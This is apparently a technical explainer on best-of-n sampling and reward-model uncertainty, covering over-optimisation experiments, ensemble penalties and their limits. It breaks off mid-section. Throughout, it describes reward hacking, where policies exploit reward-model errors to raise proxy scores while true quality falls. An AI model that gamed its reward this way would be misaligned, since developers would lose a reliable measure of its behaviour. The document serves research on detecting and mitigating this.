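# Using reward uncertainty at inference time: best-of-n selection, abstention and deferral to humans

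## Best-of-n sampling and uncertain reward models

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The language model, here called the base policy, writes n answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, scores each answer, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe the method as widely used, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that it is popular because it is simple and works with almost any model. Each extra answer takes as much computation to generate as the first, but *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that extra answers bring diminishing returns.

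The choice then depends on the reward model, a learned approximation of the quality the developer wants (the true reward). Its scores are less reliable on some answers than on others. A system that can estimate this unreliability can use the estimate at inference time, while choosing an answer, for instance to mark down candidates with uncertain scores or to hand the case to a person.

### Learning scores from comparisons

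Reward models for open-ended text usually learn from pairwise preferences. A rater reads a prompt x and two answers, and marks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ as

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

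Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. In the notation of *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, this means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where r is the score, σ is the logistic function, x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected. For mathematics and code, developers can instead train the reward model to predict whether an answer is correct, and the selection step stays the same.

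The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt does not change the predicted preferences, so a score of 3 means little by itself, and any rule that applies one cut-off to all prompts needs further calibration. The reward model also outputs a single number, which does not indicate whether the training data contained thousands of similar answers or none.

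### How far selection moves the answers

Choosing the top-scoring answer changes the distribution of answers that users see. The usual measure of the change is the KL divergence: take the answers that selection returns, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under selection than under the base policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the standard formula is

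KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, suppose that no two candidates tie, and rank answers by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The base policy spreads its answers evenly over these ranks. The best of n draws lands at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, and about 8.4 for n = 12,500. Going from 64 to 12,500 candidates takes nearly 200 times as many samples and adds only about 5.3 nats.

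Many papers treated the formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is an upper bound and showed with a small example how loose it can be. Suppose the base policy produces only two answers, with equal probability, and the reward model prefers one of them. At n = 4, selection returns the preferred answer 15 times in 16, so the true KL divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value keeps increasing. The formula overshoots when answers repeat, because further draws change nothing once the best answer is among the candidates. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate at moderate n for long free text, where the same wording almost never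 comes up twice, but it may not be for very short answers.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Reward hacking, or over-optimisation, occurs when selection or training raises the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls. Most later work on the problem builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring the effect with human judgements would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to stand in for the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and held back the rest for testing. They then ran best-of-n, using a proxy to choose the answers, and scored the chosen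 answers with the gold model.

The gold score first rose with n and then fell, while the proxy's own score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold gain over the base policy followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at the base policy's level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. They settled on this form after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it held. Larger proxies had a smaller β and so resisted over-optimisation longer. More training data helped too, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. A larger base policy had less to gain from selection, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

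One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. With n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado's swirling air and debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. By n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Gold scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many prompts.

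Gao and colleagues acknowledged limits to their set-up. The gold labels contained no noise, and the proxy and gold models might share errors that a human would not make. The experiment also did not test any gap between what raters mark and what people actually want. Still, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall without a gold model, in accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

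### Why the winner tends to be overrated

Suppose that the reward model's score is the true reward plus random error, both normally distributed and independent of each other. Then an answer that scores s points above average is, on average, better than average by only

s × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

If true quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, a candidate scored three points above average is on average only 1.5 points better than average. The reward model in this example overrates answers as often as it underrates them, but selection creates a bias because the highest-scoring of many candidates tends to have an error in its favor. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

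This kind of error wastes part of the effort but cannot explain the fall in true reward, since under the formula a higher score always means a higher expected true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to what they call extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches answers unlike those in the training data and the link between score and quality weakens. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

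*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes best-of-n sampling as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose correct answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the base policy produces both equally often. Among answers scoring above 1, correct ones are about three times as common as wrong ones, but above 3, wrong ones outnumber correct ones by roughly forty to one. Only about one answer in 1,450 scores above 3, so a sample of ten will rarely contain one, while a sample of ten thousand nearly always will. The larger sample will therefore usually return a wrong answer, because the spread of wrong answers' scores matters more here than their average.

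### Too little data, or raters who differ

A reward model can be unsure of a score because its training data contained too little about that sort of answer (epistemic uncertainty) or because raters truly differ over it (aleatoric uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction. The two kinds call for different remedies because more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no amount of extra data will improve on a forecast of 50% heads.

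*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model experiment at a more modern scale, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and n up to 8,192. It varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach. In the paper's theoretical model, the achievable gain grows like the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The useful KL divergence therefore grows with log M. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, the useful n should grow roughly in proportion to M. The gain itself grows very slowly, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 40%.

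The measured peaks fitted the square-root-of-log curve closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), but a plain log M curve fitted almost as well for that proxy (0.990) and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment does rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. Growth remained slow in the noisy runs, where about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference.

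That noise was random, so it averages out, but real disagreement often does not. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual ratings in two public preference datasets. Raters disagreed about which answer was better, by more than a slight preference, in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They attribute most of this to causes such as vague prompts or raters' preferences for longer or shorter answers. Mistakes in the answers, which one rater may miss or forgive, played a part in 14% and 24% of the cases they examined, respectively.

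The Bradley-Terry formula can in principle represent a split among raters: if 60% prefer one answer, that answer's reward should be about 0.4 points higher. In practice, developers often keep only the majority vote for each pair, which removes the split from the data. Zhang and colleagues found that even after training on every individual rating, reward models favoured one answer about as firmly on divided pairs as on pairs where the raters agreed. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that ordinary preference learning combines differing raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. This rule ignores how much each rater cares, and can pick a different answer from the one with the highest average benefit. Collecting more ratings of the same kind measures the split more precisely but doesn't remove it. Recording who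 each rater was, or what the prompt was meant to ask, might explain some of the disagreement.

### Estimating the uncertainty and acting on it

The most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores for the same answer differ. Bayesian reward models keep a range of plausible parameter values instead of a single setting, and measure uncertainty by the spread of the resulting scores. Distributional reward models output a mean and a variance for each answer, and the variance mostly captures differences between raters. Another approach trains a predictor on familiar answers and treats a large prediction error on a new answer as a sign that the reward model is unreliable on that answer. When a language model acts as the judge, one can ask it to score the same answer repeatedly and measure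 how much its verdicts vary, an idea that *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) adapts to content moderation.

These estimates measure different things, and some may carry very little information. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared an ensemble of five reward models with their own distributional one. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, the ensemble's disagreement did not track the noise. This is not very surprising, since ensembles are meant to detect missing data. But disagreement also stayed about level when they moved from ordinary chat to mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese, which is more worrying. The test comes from the developers of a rival method, and it averages over whole datasets, whereas best-of-n selection depends on differences between candidates for a single prompt. Still, it bears on the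 assumption that the reward model is badly wrong only where the estimated uncertainty is high. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, and most of this work relies on it in some form.

The mildest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to multiply it by a penalty weight λ and subtract the result from each candidate's score before choosing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* does this with ensemble disagreement. A system can also draw fewer candidates, so that selection never reaches the range where errors dominate, or abstain and return no answer when the uncertainty passes a threshold set on labelled cases. Routing sends the doubtful comparison to a stronger and more expensive model, and deferral sends it to a person. The right choice depends partly on the kind of uncertainty. If the reward model had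 too little training data, a stronger model may well judge the comparison correctly. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, there is no right answer for the stronger model to find, and a single human reviewer adds only one more opinion.

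## Penalising disagreement among five reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and three colleagues tested penalties for disagreement among reward models. They describe it as the first study of ensembles as a remedy for over-optimisation in language models trained on human feedback. They repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with five proxy reward models instead of one, and compared three ways of combining their scores.

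### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Suppose that k reward models give an answer the scores r₁ to r_k. Coste and colleagues tried these rules:

- **Mean:** (1/k) Σ rᵢ.
- **Minimum:** the lowest of the k scores, which they call worst-case optimisation.
- **Variance penalty:** mean − λ × variance, where the variance is (1/k) Σ (rᵢ − mean)². They call this uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

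Best-of-n then returns the candidate with the highest combined score. Averaging reduces random errors, but an answer can still rank first because one reward model badly overrates it. Under the minimum rule, a bad answer is selected only if every model overrates it, but a good answer also needs a high score from every model. The strength of the variance penalty depends on λ. No rule of this kind can correct a mistake that all the models share.

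Here is an invented example with five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3.0, 3.2, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| Answer B | 6.0, 2.5, 2.7, 2.4, 2.4 | 3.2 | 1.97 | 2.4 | 2.21 |

B wins on the mean only because one reward model scores it 6.0. The other four score it below A's lowest score. A wins under the other two rules. B's mean is 0.2 higher and its variance is 1.95 higher, so the choice switches to A once λ exceeds 0.2/1.95, or about 0.10.

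### How the experiment worked

The base policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open models. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 example answers. It then generated two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences labelled the better answer in each pair. They also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

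The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and used the same training data and settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers gave every member all the data because reward models trained on less performed worse. Disagreement among the members can therefore reflect only the effects of these random differences in training.

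For the test they used 1,000 prompts and values of n up to 12,500. Drawing fresh candidates for each n would have been wasteful, so they drew one batch of N answers per prompt and sorted it by proxy score. In a random subset of n answers, the answer ranked i-th from the bottom is the winner with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected result for every n from the same batch. Even so, generating and scoring the answers took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors.

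### How much the ensembles gained

With correct labels and 44-million-parameter reward models, the ensemble rules' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than a single reward model's. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the gain was up to about 75%. The abstract gives the improvement as "up to 70%". The single-model baseline is the average over the five members, each used alone.

When the labels were noisy, selecting by the mean reward still led to over-optimisation, but selecting by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not, at least up to n = 12,500. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000. With correct labels, over-optimisation was hard to see in this range even for single reward models, which was part of the reason for using noisy labels.

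When the five reward models were used individually, the one with the highest validation loss (the worst predictions on held-back comparisons) did not over-optimise, while models with lower losses did. A developer who trained five and kept the one with the lowest validation loss could therefore have picked one that did over-optimise. This is a reason to use all five, however they are combined.

In a less favourable comparison in the appendix, Coste and colleagues counted how often each rule's answer beat a single reward model's answer on the gold score, at n = 12,500 with noisy labels.

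| Size of each reward model | Mean | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |

For the 44-million-parameter models, the minimum reached 58.3%, and all three figures varied by about one point depending on which single model they faced. By win rate, averaging brought most of the benefit, and the penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 points. Both measures can be right, because a win rate counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so a penalty that mainly prevents occasional terrible choices would raise the average score much more than the win rate. Unlike a win rate, though, a percentage gain in score depends on where zero happens to fall on the gold model's scale.

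Sun and colleagues later applied the same rules, also with λ = 0.5, to five reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a public collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A single reward model was right on 82.9% of pairs, the mean on 84.8%, the variance penalty on 84.0% and the minimum on 82.4%. Both pessimistic rules were therefore less accurate than the mean. But they are meant to avoid the rare overrated answer among thousands, and a pair seldom contains one. The results do suggest that a system drawing only a few candidates should start with the plain mean.

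The gains in the original experiment persisted when the researchers varied the amount of training data and when they raised the share of wrong labels to 35%. In one published example, the prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The single reward model chose an answer that drifted into flights from San Francisco. The ensembles chose tidier answers that named the right airport and gave its distance, but the answer chosen by the minimum rule said 10.7 miles and the one chosen with the variance penalty said 23.7. These distances conflict, so at least one of the two cautious rules chose an answer with a factual error.

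### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues took their rules from earlier work in optimisation and reinforcement learning, and gave no theory for choosing between them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one expression. They treat the reward of an answer as a random quantity r with a distribution p. For an ensemble, p can simply give each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a gloomier distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence between Q and p for doing so. The cautious value of the answer is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

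min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

where E stands for an average. The adversary's best move is to multiply the probability of each score r by exp(−r/β) and rescale, which shifts weight towards low scores. Substituting this Q into the left-hand side gives the right-hand side. In the example above with β = 1, the adversary cuts the weight on answer B's score of 6.0 from 20% to under 1%.

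Expanding the formula for large β shows where the familiar rules come from:

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)] = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

Here μ is the mean, σ² is the variance, and κ₃ measures how lopsided the scores are. When β is very large, the penalty for changing p stops the adversary from changing it much, and only the mean is left. Keeping the first two terms gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact for a normal distribution, because all the later terms are zero. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all its weight on the lowest score, and the formula becomes the minimum.

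The two answers from the earlier example show how the formula moves between these limits.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | A, full formula | B, full formula | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.99 | 2.71 | 2.21 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.92 | 2.47 | −6.66 |
| Near zero | Very large | 2.80 | 2.40 | No lower limit |

The full formula switches from B to A at a β of about 4.1. It never gives B a value below 2.4, the lowest of B's five scores, but the variance penalty does for any λ above about 0.41, including 0.5, the setting that Coste and colleagues used. Hahami and colleagues warn about such values, which no reweighting of the five scores could justify.

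The variance also doesn't depend on whether the outlying score is high or low. A third answer with scores of 0.4, 3.9, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.0 has the same mean and variance as B, so the variance penalty gives both 2.21. With β = 1, the full formula gives the third answer 1.89 and B 2.71, because it penalises a single low outlier more than a single high one. Whether that is desirable depends on which kind of outlier is more often wrong.

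Uncertainty lowers an answer's score here only because of the decision to guard against the worst case. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper treats exp(r/β) as the probability of success and arrives at β log E_p[exp(r/β)], the same expression with the signs reversed. This version raises the scores of uncertain answers, and with β = 1 it would give B about 4.5.

For reinforcement learning, Hahami and colleagues offer λ = 1/(2β) as a default that needs no tuning, where β is the coefficient that already penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. They tie the two quantities together for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two play different roles and need not be equal. Best-of-n sampling has no such coefficient, so the formula helps interpret λ there but does not determine its value. The paper is purely theoretical and does not test the default against a tuned value.

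### Choosing λ and the number of members

Coste and colleagues reported their best-of-n results for λ = 0.5 because it had the best gold score, which a developer outside such an experiment does not have. They also found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, and concluded that it may not need tuning. This is encouraging, but λ = 0 is the plain mean, which had a win rate close to the penalty's, so the choice of λ could make only a limited difference.

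Increasing the ensemble from three members to four noticeably improved performance. Ensembles of four and five performed about the same in most cases, and the researchers expected little benefit from adding more.

A good λ for one set of reward models may be a poor one for another. If every score doubles, the means double but the variances quadruple, so the same λ penalises disagreement twice as heavily relative to the scores. In the example, the choice would flip at λ = 0.05 instead of 0.10. Bradley-Terry training gives meaning to the size of score differences, but reward models trained on different data, or for longer, can still spread their scores very differently. Coste and colleagues' finding of robustness to λ applies within their own set-up.

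Each reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so two models can agree on every comparison and still score the same response several points apart. *RewardUQ* warns that these offsets inflate the apparent disagreement, and that developers often overlook this.

The effect can reverse a decision. Subtracting 3.5 from both of the first reward model's scores in the example gives A −0.5 and B 2.5. The model still scores B three points above A, and no other score has changed, but the five reward models now seem to agree about B and disagree about A. With λ = 0.5, the penalised scores become 1.31 for A and 2.49 for B, and both the penalty and the minimum rule pick B. The offset doesn't change which answer has the higher mean, because it lowers both means equally. To address this, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss, proportional to (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which keeps each model's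 scores centred around zero.

Five scores are also very few for estimating a variance. With k normally distributed scores, the typical relative error is √(2/(k − 1)), which Hahami and colleagues put at about 71% for five members. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty over the full formula for small ensembles, since the later terms are even harder to estimate. In best-of-n sampling, the error also biases selection, because some doubtful answers among thousands of candidates will get five similar scores by luck, and a rule that rewards agreement will tend to select them.

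### Cheaper ways to get the uncertainty

Coste and colleagues say their method needs relatively little compute, because fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained model takes far less than pretraining a larger one. That is fair at the sizes they mostly used, where five reward models of 44 million parameters add up to about a sixth of the base policy's size. But five reward models of 1.3 billion parameters add up to more than four times its size, and all five must score every candidate. *From Curiosity to Caution* objects that a good reward model needs resources similar to the base language model's, so most organisations train only one per domain. It proposes a penalty that works with a single reward model.

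Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can save memory by freezing the pretrained weights and learning a small correction to each weight matrix, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. The members of a LoRA ensemble share one large model and differ only in their corrections. Each still needs its own pass through the model, so the savings are mostly in training and storage. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier experiments in which LoRA ensembles helped best-of-n about as much as full ensembles did, while ensembles that varied only the last layer brought limited gains. It also notes a criticism that LoRA members turn out too similar unless training deliberately makes them differ.

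Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, got better results from ensembling only the last layer. Their reward model has one shared body and three separate linear scoring heads, and uses the lowest of the three scores. A single pass through the body produces all three, so scoring takes little more compute than with one reward model. The gold score was similar to that of a full ensemble of three, and the multi-head model was trained with one pass over the data instead of the full ensemble's three.

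This result calls for caution, partly because the test used reinforcement learning rather than best-of-n. Ahmed and colleagues also used only three ensemble members because they believed earlier work had found no gain from four or five, but Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gain from the fourth. The multi-head model therefore matched a weaker ensemble than the one Coste and colleagues recommend.

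Yang and colleagues avoid the need for several members by using a Laplace approximation. After training one reward model, they measure how sharply the training objective curves around the final LoRA weights. Where it curves sharply, the data fix the weights closely, and where it is flat, quite different weights would have fitted about as well. This gives a normal distribution over the weights with some covariance Σ. If g is the gradient of an answer's score with respect to the weights, the variance of that score is

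gᵀΣg.

An answer gets a high variance when its score depends on weights that the training data left uncertain.

The test closely followed that of Coste and colleagues (Coste is also a co-author here), and the reward model was trained from a 70-million-parameter model. The gold score of a single unpenalised reward model fell at high n, and subtracting a multiple of the variance improved it considerably. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked about as well. This is useful because the standard deviation is proportional to the scale of the scores, so its penalty weight does not depend on that scale.

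A plain ensemble also clearly beat the single reward model, and applying the Laplace approximation to every member of an ensemble did better still. The penalty in this combination adds up the members' individual variances. It ignores how far their scores differ, because the calculation treats the members as independent estimates and measures only the uncertainty of their average. The improvement suggests that uncertainty within each reward model can be useful without any direct measure of disagreement.

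*RewardUQ* compares the widest range of these estimates: ensembles of small scoring heads, LoRA ensembles, dropout (switching off random parts of the network at scoring time and measuring how much the score varies) and a Bayesian linear head. The linear head applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer alone. The language model turns each answer into a list of numbers z, and the uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H accumulates the differences between chosen and rejected answers in the training data. The uncertainty is high for answers that differ in ways the training comparisons rarely covered.

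The researchers trained models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and tested them on RewardBench. They put an interval around each score and called a prediction confident if the intervals of the two answers did not overlap. They ranked methods by adding credit for confident correct predictions and subtracting it for confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head came first in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of scoring heads on one of the three datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also tested methods on three preference datasets and found that dropout, ensembles and statistical intervals generally improved on having no uncertainty estimate, but by amounts that varied with the dataset and the measure. The paper's own method did best.

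In *RewardUQ*, the starting model mattered more than the method. The linear head and the ensemble of scoring heads leave the language model frozen, and they did much better when it had already been fine-tuned on 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, LoRA ensembles and dropout did better, since both fine-tune the model. Larger models brought diminishing improvements, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. *RewardUQ* deliberately tested the uncertainty estimates without using them to select or train anything, so its ranking does not show which method would choose the best answer from 12,500 candidates.

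## When every reward model makes the same mistake

The minimum rule and the variance penalty depend on disagreement between reward models to detect a bad answer. Suppose we add a third candidate, C, to A and B from the earlier example. C is a bad answer, but all five reward models overrate it, with scores of 4.0, 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0.

| | Mean | Variance | Minimum | Penalised score, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
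| Answer A | 3.0 | 0.02 | 2.8 | 2.99 |
| Answer B | 3.2 | 1.97 | 2.4 | 2.21 |
| Answer C | 4.0 | 0.004 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

C wins under every rule. Raising λ only widens C's lead over A, because C's scores vary even less than A's. How often this happens in practice depends on how similar the reward models' mistakes are. The five members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles had a lot in common, since they started from one pretrained model and learned from the same data.

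### Copies of one pretrained model

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) had already reported problems with ensembles of this kind. Gleave and Irving copied one pretrained language model of 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new scoring layer with random starting values, and fine-tuned it on a random half of a set of human comparisons between summaries. If disagreement shows where the reward models need more training data, it should help to have people label the comparisons on which the models disagree most. Gleave and Irving used the ensemble's disagreement to select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Training on these was no more accurate than training on 4,096 comparisons picked at random.

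To test whether the uncertainty estimates were the problem, Gleave and Irving trained another model on all the human data and used it to generate the labels, so they knew the exact probability behind each one. They could then check whether the ensemble members disagreed most where the ensemble's predictions were most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and proposed pretraining several models separately. They tested only summarisation and said results might differ on other tasks.

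### Varying the pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran that more compute-intensive experiment in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each model's random seed determined its starting weights and which part of the pretraining text it read. They then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining to ensembles of five that shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning.

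Coste and colleagues had used labels from a gold model. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and between replies from an assistant. Their third task, summarising news without factual errors, used labels for single examples instead of comparisons.

The 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often chose different summaries in best-of-n sampling. With n = 64, two reward models that shared their pretraining chose the same summary 43% of the time, and two with different pretraining did so 26% of the time. Random choice would give under 2% agreement.

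The researchers also had the other reward models score the summaries each model chose. The average score from the choosing model itself rose from 0.67 at n = 1 to 2.88 at n = 64. Reward models with the same pretraining gave the n = 64 choices an average of 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore share part of their overrating, and averaging their scores doesn't remove that part.

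### What averaging, diversity and the penalty each added

To judge the final answers, Eisenstein and colleagues trained a larger T5 reward model. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which this evaluator scored the selected answer above an ordinary answer from the base policy. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward models, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for assistant replies:

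| | Summaries, mean | Summaries, mean minus standard deviation | Replies, mean | Replies, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 89.5% | 81.6% | 79.7% |
| Five with different fine-tuning only | 87.3% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Average single reward model | 85.3% | – | 77.9% | – |

For summaries, averaging five reward models that shared their pretraining added 2.0 points, and varying the pretraining added another 2.7. Penalising disagreement by subtracting the standard deviation then took away half a point. Across the two tasks, three reward model sizes and two kinds of ensemble, the penalty beat the plain mean in three of twelve comparisons, all on summaries with the smaller reward models, and by at most one point. It lost all six comparisons on assistant replies, where at the largest size it erased about half of the gain from the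 ensemble with varied pretraining. Most of the benefit came from averaging and diversity, and very little from penalising disagreement.

These tests stop at n = 64, far below the 12,500 candidates that Coste and colleagues drew. The winners' scores from differently pretrained models were still rising at that point, so best-of-n had not yet reached the range where a penalty should matter most.

The evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore ran a second check with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on this data. PaLM 2 also preferred responses chosen by ensembles to those chosen by single reward models. The advantage of varied pretraining was statistically significant for summaries, but the differences between kinds of ensemble were not significant for assistant replies.

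### A free constant for each prompt

Eisenstein and colleagues had to adjust the reward models' scores before combining them. The zero point of a model's scores is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt, as if the model added a constant C(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x. Because C(x) can vary with the prompt, subtracting the model's overall average score does not remove it.

If one reward model shifts its scores for every answer to a prompt by the same amount, a ranking by the mean stays the same, but a ranking by the minimum or the median can change. Suppose one of five reward models scores every answer to some prompt ten points too low. The minimum rule will then return whichever answer that model ranks highest, regardless of the other four models' scores. On the next prompt, a different model may score too low.

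To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models with the same centring term that *RewardUQ* later used, at a weight of 0.01. At selection time, a system could also subtract each reward model's average score over the n candidates, since C(x) is the same for every candidate.

Both repairs make scores comparable between reward models, but not between prompts. Suppose one prompt has two excellent answers, another has two wrong ones, and raters prefer the better answer in each pair equally often. After the repair, the scores could be 0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts. A rule that accepts anything above zero would return a wrong answer to the second prompt and reject an excellent answer to the first. The scores show how an answer compares with other answers to the same prompt, so no single cut-off on the raw score can separate answers that are good enough from those that aren't.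 Reward models trained on labels for single answers, such as the factuality models in this study, don't have the free constant, so they didn't need repair.

### Hacks that the ensembles did not stop

Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the base policy generates. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to produce answers with high scores, and in these experiments it moved the policy much further in KL divergence. As training went on, pairs of reward models ranked five new summaries of the same post less and less similarly. The rank correlation fell most when the penalty on KL divergence was weak, and it was lower for reward models with different pretraining. This helps ensembles to some extent, because their members disagree more as the policy produces unfamiliar answers. A developer could treat rising disagreement as a signal to stop training.

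Diverse ensembles resisted over-optimisation better than single reward models or ensembles with shared pretraining. When Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on the summarisation task, using 770-million-parameter reward models, the evaluator's score fell from 1.51 to 1.43 for single reward models and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean of five with shared pretraining, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for the mean of five with different pretraining. With the smallest reward models, however, even the diverse ensemble's score fell, from −0.34 to −0.82, and subtracting the standard deviation from the ensemble's mean made the final score slightly worse (−0.96). PaLM 2 detected more over-optimisation than the T5 evaluator, which suggests that the T5 evaluator shared some of the errors the policy had learned to exploit.

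The researchers then looked for specific habits that the trained policies had picked up:

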